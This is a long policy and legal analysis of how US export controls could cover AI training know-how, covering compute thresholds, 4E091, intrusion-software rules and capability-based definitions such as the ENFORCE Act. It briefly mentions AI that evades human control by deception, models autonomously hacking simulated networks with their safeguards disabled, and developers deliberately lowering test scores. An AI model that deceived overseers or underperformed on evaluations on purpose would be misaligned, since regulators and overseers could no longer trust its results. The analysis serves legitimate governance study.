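The 400 MHz example supports a narrow reading, under which know-how is "required" only if the controlled characteristic cannot be achieved without it. The glossary also allows different products to share "required" technology, which makes a wider reading possible. Under that reading, know-how that contributes materially to making a listed model could qualify even if developers routinely use it for smaller models. The two readings give very different results for a model trained with over 10^26 operations.

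| Know-how | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The published method of backpropagation | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations |
| An unpublished way to restart a 30,000-chip run after a fault | Probably not covered, since runs just below the threshold use it too | Covered |
| The sample recipe | Not covered | Covered if it would help in a run above 10^26 |
| A private program that removes duplicate web pages | Not covered | Covered, even when a small company uses it |

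Under the narrow reading, the entry is easy to comply with but covers almost nothing. The wide reading covers the sample recipe, but also much of the unpublished work that any machine-learning team does. It would also be hard to apply, because a small company that wrote a program to remove duplicate pages cannot know whether the largest laboratories would find it useful.

The narrow reading is the better interpretation of the law. It gives effect to the word "peculiarly" and agrees with Brockmann's view in the SIPRI backgrounder that basic learning algorithms would mostly fail the test even when the finished model is controlled. To help exporters, Brockmann recommends that governments publish guidance on when algorithms, training data and models count as "required". He also suggests new control-list entries for sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

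If the parent were defined by its purpose, the "required" test could be applied to that purpose, because the glossary does not limit "characteristics" to numbers. In an entry on military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is "for military use", and any technology peculiar to that use counts, however minor. If BIS listed models for choosing military targets, a method of labelling pictures of camouflaged tanks would probably be "required". The sample recipe would not be, because it works equally well for a model that answers questions about phone bills.

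### The attempt to define "peculiarly responsible"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015) proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible". It used the "catch and release" structure that the bureau had already adopted for "specially designed". The definition first caught anything used in the development, production or use of an item subject to the regulations, then released anything that met one of several exceptions. One exception covered information identical to that used with certain uncontrolled or lightly controlled products already in production. Another covered information whose developer knew from the start that it would serve such products as well as listed ones.

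The sample recipe would have been easy to catch, since a laboratory uses it to develop models. Whether it qualified for release would have depended on the laboratory's plans. A laboratory that meant to use the recipe on small unlisted models as well as its largest ones could have relied on the second exception, but a laboratory that developed it solely for one listed flagship model could not. Two companies with identical methods could therefore have reached opposite answers, and an official would have needed their internal records to check either answer.

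Two commenters supported the proposal but suggested changes. Twelve others objected that it was confusing and dramatically widened the controls. The "catch" explains their concern, because it referred to any item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items. BIS agreed with the critics and dropped the definition in 2016. Instead, it changed the 400 MHz example to say expressly that methods D and E are "peculiarly responsible" for making the controlled product.

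Exporters therefore have an example instead of a general definition, and the example depends on a threshold that some methods can reach and others cannot. Such a threshold works for a processor's speed, but not for a total operation count, which grows every day a cluster runs. An entry for AI would need its own worked examples, including one for a method that saves compute.

### Advice about a public algorithm

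Published information, such as a published training method, is outside the regulations, but helping a foreign laboratory use published information can still be restricted, as the encryption controls show. Under the licence note to entry 5E002, which covers technology for encryption products, technical assistance that draws on US technology may need authorisation if the person giving it intends to aid the development or production of encryption products controlled under 5A002 or 5D002. This applies even if the encryption algorithm is public or comes from another country.

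The note reflects the difference between knowing an algorithm and knowing how to implement it. A textbook can explain a cipher completely, but an engineer who has built secure products also knows which shortcuts leak the key. The idea of mixture-of-experts routing is also public, but making it work on a large cluster takes experience. A note like the one in 5E002 could apply to an engineer who spends a month helping a foreign laboratory do that, and so restrict the transfer of some tacit skill without anyone having to write the skill down.

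Such a note would still need a parent item. 5E002 refers to 5A002 and 5D002 to identify the products that the assistance must aid, and the list has no equivalent for AI models. The note also depends on intent. An engineer might give the same advice under a signed consulting contract and in a conversation about a conference paper, but only the contract is good evidence of intent.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

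Governments have tried to control technology for developing one kind of software, and the United States took almost eight years to publish a rule adopting the control. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict tools for breaking into computers. Its definition of "intrusion software" covers software specially designed or modified to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or make a program carry out external instructions.

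The member governments listed equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and they separately listed technology for developing intrusion software. Because they did not list intrusion software itself, a person who crossed the border with a virus on their laptop was not carrying a listed item, though explaining how to write the virus might count as exporting listed technology.

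The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a US version in May 2015, with the technology control in a new paragraph, 4E001.c. BIS said this technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Exports to every country except Canada would need a licence, with almost no exceptions. By default, BIS would deny a licence for anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also demand the relevant sections of an applicant's source code.

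BIS asked companies how many additional licences they would need, including for deemed exports, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research on vulnerabilities. Many commenters replied that the technology control could cripple such research.

Their objection follows from how security researchers work. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then explains the program to the browser's maker. That explanation may be exactly what another person would need to develop intrusion software. If the maker's engineers were abroad, or foreign nationals on temporary visas in California, the researcher could have needed a licence to warn them, and the flaw would have gone unrepaired while the researcher waited for it. The exclusion for published information was little help, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret until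 the maker has repaired it.

The "required" test did not help people who repair software flaws either, because they need the same knowledge as people who exploit those flaws. BIS had included the word in its draft of 4E001.c, but knowledge of how to defeat a browser's protections is peculiarly responsible for what intrusion software does, so it counts as "required" even on the narrow reading.

The United States went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text rather than amend the proposal alone. The changes came out in December 2017. For equipment and software, the members replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", which describes an attacker's tools more closely. Base's *ECCN 4D004* reproduces the resulting US entry for software. The members also exempted software that only delivers authorised updates.

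For technology, they added a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Under the US definitions, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), a table by the law firm Akin Gump, also gives a second note, which preserves governments' right to check that exporters are complying. In that table, 4E001.c no longer contains the word "required", although BIS maintained in 2016 that the "required" test applies to technology entries generally.

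BIS published its rule adopting the controls in the Federal Register in October 2021, and it took effect in 2022. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is restricted for certain government users and for exporters who have reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system. Exporters still needed guidance on the exemptions. A document from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) includes the question of whether technology under 4E001.c becomes EAR99 when someone exports it for vulnerability disclosure. The question arises because the same explanation may or may not need a licence, depending on who receives it and why.

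### What the intrusion-software case means for AI training

Paragraph 4E001.c covers technology for developing something that is defined but has no entry of its own. BIS could use the same structure to work around the missing parent item, controlling technology for developing a defined class of AI models without listing their weights. It would still have to choose the characteristic that defines the class, and the compute-saving paradox would return if it chose a number of operations.

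The case also shows the risk of controlling "development", a term that includes design research. In software, research and development are often the same activity, so a control aimed at people who write hacking tools also affected people who study flaws. A broad control on developing advanced models could likewise apply to ablation experiments and discussions of why a training run failed. BIS learned about the problem in 2015 because it published a proposal before making a rule. It would be sensible to do so again, although consulting on a secret training method risks disclosing it.

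The "required" test raises a different underlying problem for AI, however. It covers knowledge of how to exploit a flaw, along with a great deal of useful work, because that knowledge is specific to intrusion software. The sample recipe isn't specific to any class of model, so the test doesn't cover it on the narrow reading. Wassenaar was also able to define intrusion software by what it does to a computer's defences, but training methods have no comparable feature that separates a harmful use from a harmless one.

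The exemptions would be hard to copy for the same reason. They work because a researcher can identify who is responsible for a repair and share information with them for the purpose of making it. An exemption for telling a developer about a dangerous fault in its AI model would be just as easy to write, but such a report seldom needs to include a training method. For the sample recipe, the obvious exemption would be for training civilian models. That would cover most of the transfers a company wants to make, and the recipient could later use the recipe to train a military model.

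Security researchers also need to talk to outsiders constantly, whereas AI laboratories try to keep their best methods secret. A control on training know-how would therefore interfere less with reports between companies than with conversations among a laboratory's own staff, many of whom may be foreign nationals. The general licence attached to 3E905, which lets chip makers keep sharing technology with existing employees, is a closer precedent for that problem than the exemption for vulnerability disclosure.

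Sharing also has different consequences in the two fields. Knowledge of a browser flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the browser's maker has repaired it and users have installed the update, whereas the sample recipe would remain just as useful after a laboratory shared it.

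## Definitions keyed to training compute

The rescinded 4E091, the only entry BIS has written for AI models in general, defined them by the number of operations used to train them. Its notes on fine-tuning, distillation and open models show how much drafting a single compute threshold needs, even when the controlled item is a file.

### The text of 4E091

The heading states the whole control: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added three technical notes on how to apply those two terms and two ordinary notes that list exclusions.

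"Parameters" here means the values a model learns during training, which are its weights. Engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, so the sample recipe's configuration file contains no "parameters", even if a laboratory used it to train a listed model. The entry also leaves out architecture and code. BIS thought these were useless to a hostile government that had neither the weights nor the thousands of advanced chips needed to train its own model.

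Exporters would have needed a licence to send listed weights anywhere in the world. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 friendly destinations, such as Japan and Germany, and denial for the rest. It exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in those places or in the United States, so most US laboratories could have kept foreign staff working on their models. The entry also covered weights made abroad on chips subject to US rules. BIS believed that nobody could perform 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

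### Counting the operations

BIS explained the count with a very small model, a single layer of numbers that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs. The layer has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of training data, the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N. The software then works backwards from the error. This costs 4N, because for each weight it has to calculate how the error depends on the weight and also how it depends on the input, which any earlier layer would need. One piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and a data set of D pieces takes:

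C = 6ND

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the fragments into which software divides a text. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations

The model is just under the threshold, so the laboratory could export its weights without a licence under 4E091. If the laboratory later trains the same model on another 400 billion tokens of medical text, it adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.002 × 10^26, and the weights now need a licence, although training compute has risen by only about 1 per cent. Every numerical threshold produces cases like this, and they are tolerable if companies can predict them, as they can here.

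The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the work a transformer does to compare tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of weights used for each token, which may be a small fraction of the total. A company close to the threshold would need a proper count, since BIS asked for all relevant operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This seems to mean that exporters should count from the mathematics of the model and ignore how efficiently the chips ran. Under 4E091, an operation on 8-bit numbers also counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas a chip's score under 3A090 depends on the bit length of the numbers it handles.

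Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. Suppose the laboratory takes its model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and, instead of training it on medical text, has it generate a trillion tokens of answers to mathematics problems. Generation needs only the forward step, which takes 2N operations per token, or 10^24 in total. The laboratory then trains the model on the best 100 billion tokens, which takes another 3 × 10^23. If only the training counts, the total is 9.93 × 10^25 and the model stays off the list. If generation counts too, the total is 1.003 × 10^26 and the model is listed. BIS included "all steps" of later training but excluded the "collection and curation" of training data, and a lawyer could argue that generating answers falls under either phrase. The ambiguity mattered less when developers used little compute for reinforcement learning.

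### Models that learn from other models

BIS foresaw that a developer might train a huge model, use it to train a small one and export only the small one. A technical note therefore applies when more than 10 per cent of the student model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single teacher model. The developer must then add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, the developer must also add all the operations used to train the teacher.

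Suppose a student model with 50 billion weights is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its own training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent of the threshold. Its teacher is the unpublished model from the earlier example, which was trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

| Share of the student's data written by the teacher | What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | The student's training only | 3 × 10^24 |
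| 20 per cent | The student's training, the teacher's writing (2 × 10^24) and the teacher's training (9.9 × 10^25) | 1.04 × 10^26 |

The count rises about 35-fold when the share goes from 10 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the student needs a licence but the teacher, a larger and probably more capable model, does not.

The developer may also be unable to calculate the total. If it bought the answers from another company through a paid online service, it would have to know how many operations that company used to train its model, which the company may keep secret. BIS placed no new restrictions on access through such services, so a foreign laboratory could still have collected a listed model's answers and trained on them without receiving its weights.

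### Models built on open weights

Published weights, like published methods, fall outside the export regulations. Note 1 to the entry extended this exclusion to closed models built on published ones, unless the developer's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

The entry has two notes numbered 2, and legal commentators took the 25 per cent to refer to different ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the figure as 25 per cent of the total training operations, which fits Technical Note 2, the general definition of "operations". National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) gives it as 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, which fits the ordinary Note 2, on the number of operations needed to match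 the best published model.

The text supports the reference to the ordinary note. BIS called that note "Note 2 to the ECCN" in its introduction to the rule, but the arithmetic is stronger evidence. A model falls under the entry only if its total is at least 10^26 operations, so a quarter of that total is always at least 2.5 × 10^25. On Perkins Coie's version, the fixed figure could therefore never be the higher of the two, and BIS would have had no reason to include it. On the other version, the fixed figure applies until matching the best published model takes more than 10^26 operations, and the percentage applies after that. The arithmetic also suggests that the figure of 2 × 10^25 in BIS's introduction is a slip, since the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25, exactly a quarter of the threshold.

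The choice of reading could determine whether a company needs a licence. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the best then published, and adds 2.6 × 10^25 of its own, for a total of 1.16 × 10^26. It needs a licence on the better reading, which allows 2.5 × 10^25, but not on Perkins Coie's, which allows 2.9 × 10^25.

### The rising floor

The ordinary Note 2 also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download. The note sets the floor at the number of operations needed to train a model "as capable" as the best published one using the most efficient published methods. Perkins Coie's description is closer to the text than National Law Review's, which sets the floor at the number needed to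 train the most advanced published model itself. If an open developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train that model, but published methods could have matched it with 2 × 10^26, the floor would be 2 × 10^26.

The floor could rise, but BIS said it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that a company whose model was off the list could rely on it staying off. The floor had no effect when the rule came out, because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

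This exclusion added a performance test to an entry that otherwise depended only on training compute. To find the performance floor, someone had to decide which published model was the most capable "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but BIS did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. Exporters could rely on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, or they could ask BIS to classify the model.

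The clause has a more serious weakness with secret know-how, because it sets the floor by published methods while a closed laboratory trains with unpublished ones. With the floor at 2 × 10^26, a laboratory could train a model with the sample recipe using 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If the threefold saving holds at that scale, the model would match one that took 5.7 × 10^26 by ordinary methods. It would be well ahead of anything published and still be excluded. In the same rule, BIS itself explained that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let their developers get more from the same computing resources.

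### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the size of the data set and the amount of compute. It acknowledged that researchers disagreed about the best balance between weights and data, but said they generally agreed that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". That condition matters for controls on training techniques, because compute predicts performance when methods stay the same and these controls target changes in method.

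A compute threshold is also easy to administer. Developers set a compute budget before a run begins, so a company can find out whether it will need a licence before it has anything to export. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists as further advantages that regulators can measure compute, detect it and deny it to others, and that only a few companies make the chips. Disclosing the figure also reveals little, since a competitor who learns that a model took 10^26 operations knows roughly what it cost but not how to build it.

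BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models in January 2025, so the entry covered no model that existed when it took effect.

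BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available, but the entry did not last long enough for that. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the whole rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to examine the legal status of the press release. The entry stayed in the regulations for another year, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid.

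The rescission is weak evidence about whether the definition worked. Morrison Foerster attributes the opposition to the rule's impact on industry and on US partners, who objected to worldwide licensing of chips. No exporter ever had to count operations under 4E091, and BIS never had to check a count.

BIS still uses compute thresholds, but its November 2026 rule applies them to data centres instead of models. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. That equals about 2,400 A100 chips, which would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations at full speed on 16-bit numbers. The threshold measures how fast a customer can compute, and the exporter doesn't need to know anything about the model.

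### The argument over compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly propose them as a first filter. In a detailed 2024 defence, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute to pick out models for closer examination, and other evidence to decide what precautions a developer must take. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly treats thresholds as a useful pre-screen that cannot govern what happens to a model after training.

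Critics think a compute threshold can mislead even when it is used only as a filter. Sara Hooker, in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". One concern is that better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability. Another is that developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations misses. According to the same paper, Pistillo and Villalobos count inference among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds. A developer can get better results without further training by letting a model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best.

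Legislators have not yet adjusted to this change. *Beyond Training* surveys the existing thresholds and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes a duty related to inference. Yet *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that developers were already using about four times as much compute for inference as for training. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication between chips than pretraining, so a run is easier to spread across several sites, where officials are less likely to notice it.

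*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, accepts that imperfect proxies can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators like them. But it gives pretraining compute as a good example of a proxy that can go wrong. In a 2024 paper on defining "frontier model", the Institute for Law and AI considered adding other elements, such as measured capabilities and deployment context. A mixed definition could correct some of the errors of one based only on compute, although deployment context wouldn't help define a training recipe, because recipes aren't deployed.

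The critics are right that compute thresholds are imprecise, but an imprecise filter is acceptable if someone reviews the results. A company that accidentally exceeds a safety law's threshold has to write some documents. Under an export control, the threshold itself determines whether sending a file is legal, and there may be no review before the file is sent. Compute thresholds therefore have to be more accurate in export law than in safety laws, where most of them appear.

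### Thresholds in other laws

Other laws also use training compute to decide who has duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, regulate the safety practices of large developers. The US Treasury Department's outbound-investment rule, in effect since January 2025, restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies.

| Law | Training operations | Effect of passing the threshold |
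|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The developer has similar duties |
| US outbound-investment rule | More than 10^23 | US investors must notify the Treasury |
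| US outbound-investment rule | More than 10^25, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences | US investors may not make the investment |

A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be at almost ten times the European threshold but just under the thresholds in California and New York. Thresholds differ partly because the rules have different purposes. A duty to assess risks can reasonably start at a lower threshold than a ban on sending weights abroad, and an investor has to judge a company's plans before the model exists.

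None of these laws was meant to control know-how. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the European threshold and an earlier American one, which required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, govern what developers must do and barely address who may obtain the resulting capability, which is the purpose of export controls. A laboratory could comply with the safety laws and still give the sample recipe to a foreign competitor, because those laws regulate how it manages its own models. The outbound-investment rule would not prevent this either, because the laboratory would not be investing money.

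The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. They used cost because distillation would involve far too few operations to trigger the main threshold. A cost test creates a different problem for exporters, since the same run costs less each year as chips improve.

### Techniques that need little training compute

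A compute threshold is a rough measure of a model, but it often measures nothing relevant about a technique, because some of the most useful techniques take little compute to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could perform 10^24 operations in 29 days. A foreign laboratory with a secret post-training method could download an open model and improve it on such a cluster without coming near any threshold aimed at frontier models.

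Methods for reasoning at inference need even less training compute. Suppose a laboratory has its model write 100 answers to each question and has a reliable way to pick the best one. The selection method may improve the answers as much as a larger model would, but using it requires no training operations. Where developers do train a model to reason at length, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the additional training can be extremely efficient and still improve performance significantly.

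In distillation, the valuable knowledge is which questions to put to the teacher model and which of its answers to discard. The technical note in 4E091 could have pushed a student model over the compute threshold by counting the teacher's operations toward the student's total. But the entry would have controlled only the student's weights, not a list of the best questions or a program that filters the answers.

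The sample recipe has no compute figure either until someone trains with it, and the figure could be measured in several ways. Finding the recipe took 40 trials and 4 × 10^25 operations. Using it for its original purpose takes 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the resulting model is as good as one that took 10^26. The recipient might be planning a run of 10^24 or 10^27 operations, and might not tell the sender which. An entry that controlled "training methods above 10^26 operations" would need to specify which of these figures it meant. If it meant the compute used to find the recipe, a laboratory that happened to find it in fewer trials would be more likely to fall below the threshold. If it meant the compute the recipient planned to use, the entry would become an end-use control.

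### Controlling the know-how behind a large model

A drafter could use a model's training compute as the threshold instead of setting a figure for the method itself. The entry might cover "unpublished technology used to train a model with 10^26 or more operations". A laboratory knows whether it has trained such a model. The wording discloses no method, and it covers code, memos and conversation equally. Saying "used" instead of "required" would also avoid the question of which know-how is peculiarly responsible for crossing the threshold, provided BIS made clear that the usual "required" test did not apply.

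A large training run uses almost everything a laboratory knows, so the entry would be about as broad as the wide reading of "required". Some of the know-how belongs to suppliers. A company that sells data-cleaning software to a dozen customers would have to ask whether any had used it in a run above 10^26 operations, and customers may refuse to say.

A compute threshold could also make the same method controlled partway through a training run. An engineer could explain a method to a foreign colleague on Monday without a licence, but need one to continue on Wednesday because the run had passed 10^26 operations on Tuesday. A laboratory could prepare by treating its know-how as controlled from the start of any run planned to exceed the threshold, but it would then restrict conversations that the law still allowed.

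A large laboratory and a start-up that has only trained small models might also discover the same method independently. If the entry covers a method only when its holder has used it in a large training run, the start-up can export the method freely and the control achieves little. If a large run by anyone is enough, the start-up needs a licence because of a run it does not know about. BIS could reduce the problem by limiting the entry to know-how that came from the large model's developer, but a foreign buyer would then buy the method from the start-up.

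The compute-saving paradox would also remain, because a run that the sample recipe cuts to 3.3 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover that run, but also the routine know-how of every company that trains models a tenth of the size.

Restricting the entry to know-how used *only* in runs above the threshold would exempt the duplicate-page program and most suppliers. Entry 3E905 has a limit of this kind. But laboratories test training methods on small runs before using them on large ones. The developers of the sample recipe tested it at 1 per cent of full scale, so the restricted entry would have excluded it before they used it on a large model.

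## Definitions keyed to what a model can do or how much a technique improves it

Governments worry about what a model can do, and an operation count is only a stand-in for that. A drafter could instead list models that have certain capabilities, or techniques that improve a model by at least a set amount. These criteria are closer to governments' concern than training compute is, but they are much harder to measure.

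### The ENFORCE Act

The *ENFORCE Act* (2024) defined the AI systems it covered by capability. Members of both parties introduced the bill, H.R. 8315, in the US House of Representatives in May 2024. It would have let the president require export licences for any "covered artificial intelligence system", meaning one that "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill's examples are making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A system would count even if it had safeguards meant to keep users away from these capabilities.

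A second clause added systems that "can reasonably be expected" to have such capabilities, for instance because they are technically similar to models in which the capabilities emerged unexpectedly.

SIIA, a software trade body, pointed out in its *Letter Re Markup of H.R. 8315* (2024) that the bill adapted its wording from the definition of "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order used that definition to decide who had to report to the government, and it covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights that someone could "easily" modify. The bill dropped the minimum size and changed "easily" to "foreseeably", so it covered more models, and being covered had a heavier consequence.

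Congress meant this definition to be temporary. The Commerce Department would have had 365 days to write a final one, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and would then have had to keep it up to date. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the bill gave BIS authority over these systems without requiring BIS to use it. Vague wording is tolerable in a law that sets the outer limit of an agency's power, but an engineer has to be able to tell from a control-list entry whether a particular file needs a licence. The bill left the writing of those entries to BIS.

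The bill would also have covered more know-how than 4E091 did. It would have let the president require a licence from Americans anywhere in the world for "other activities that may support the design, development" or use of a covered system. Explaining the sample recipe to a foreign laboratory building such a system would probably have qualified, and nobody would have had to show that the recipe was "required". The 40 values in the recipe's configuration file have no dangerous capability by themselves, though a lawyer might have argued that they fell under the bill's definition of an AI system, which included "any numerical parameters associated with" its implementation.

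The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) records no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Capability-based definitions have since reappeared in AI safety bills. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. A reporting duty can work with a loose definition because a developer who is unsure can report anyway. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*,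 a newer export-control bill, returns to regulating hardware and would require licences for certain chips bound for countries of concern.

### "Could foreseeably be modified"

Without these words, a developer could export a model just below the threshold and leave the buyer to improve it. But improving a finished model is cheap, and the improvement can be large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models and found that most improved performance on some benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

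Suppose a model needs 10^26 training operations to become dangerous at some task, and a known technique improves performance at that task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then foreseeably reach the same level, so the bill's definition would cover it too. The next technique researchers publish would lower the limit again, even though the exported file had not changed.

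In *AI Export Controls*, the think tank American Action Forum objected that the language could cover facial recognition systems in airports and banks, because armies can also use them to track people. That example is a stretch given the bill's own examples, which are far more serious. But the words "such as" make the bill's examples illustrative, so an airport supplier couldn't be certain that its systems were excluded. The think tank also warned that the clause on technical similarity might cover models still in development. A developer would have particular trouble with that clause, because comparing its models with its rivals' would require knowing how the rivals built theirs.

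Without such a clause, though, a capability entry would have nothing to apply to during training. Unlike a compute budget, a model's capability is unknown until the laboratory tests it. Foreign engineers may work on the run for months before anyone knows whether their colleagues' explanations concerned a controlled model. Capability can also change between versions of the same named model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. An entry that required success in at least half of all attempts would have covered only the newer version.

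### Who runs the test, and which test

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

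This is about as clear as a capability result gets, and it bears directly on the ENFORCE Act's example of automated hacking. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as the bill's definition required. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. An exporter who wanted to avoid a licence would argue that the test did not show an ability to attack the bill's "wide range of potential targets".

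Other tests of GPT-6 Astra gave very different scores. FrontierCyber is a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and the figures for it below come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular. The ExploitBench figures come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology site.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Success in every completed run |
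| ExploitBench | 100 per cent |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months | 39 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 63 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 30 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 39 per cent |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0 per cent |

An entry for "models that solve at least half of a recognised set of hacking problems" would cover this model on three of the seven rows. The difficulty labels don't help much, since the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. BIS would have to name the test in the entry, and developers would then know which test their models had to score below half on to avoid the control.

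The definition would also have to specify the test conditions. When Claude Mythos attacked the older simulated network, it was limited to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI noted that performance was still rising at that limit. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the model could use more. Scores also depend on prompts and tools, so a developer that wanted a low score could get one by putting little effort into them.

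SIIA proposed leaving the testing of dual-use models to the US AI Safety Institute. A government tester has less reason than the developer to want a low score, but it needs access to the model, skilled staff and time, and the developer can't legally export anything while it waits. BIS classifies goods partly by asking the exporter for technical data. For capability tests, it would have to produce the data itself or trust a company whose sales depend on the result.

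Even an honest developer may be unable to tell whether its model has a given capability. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A safety policy can call for extra precautions in such a case, but a control-list entry must either cover the model or not. If the entry covered only proven capability, developers would have a reason to test less. If it covered any model whose developer could not rule the capability out, a small company that had never tested for hacking ability would need a licence for a fairly weak model.

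### Best performance, reliable performance and worn-out tests

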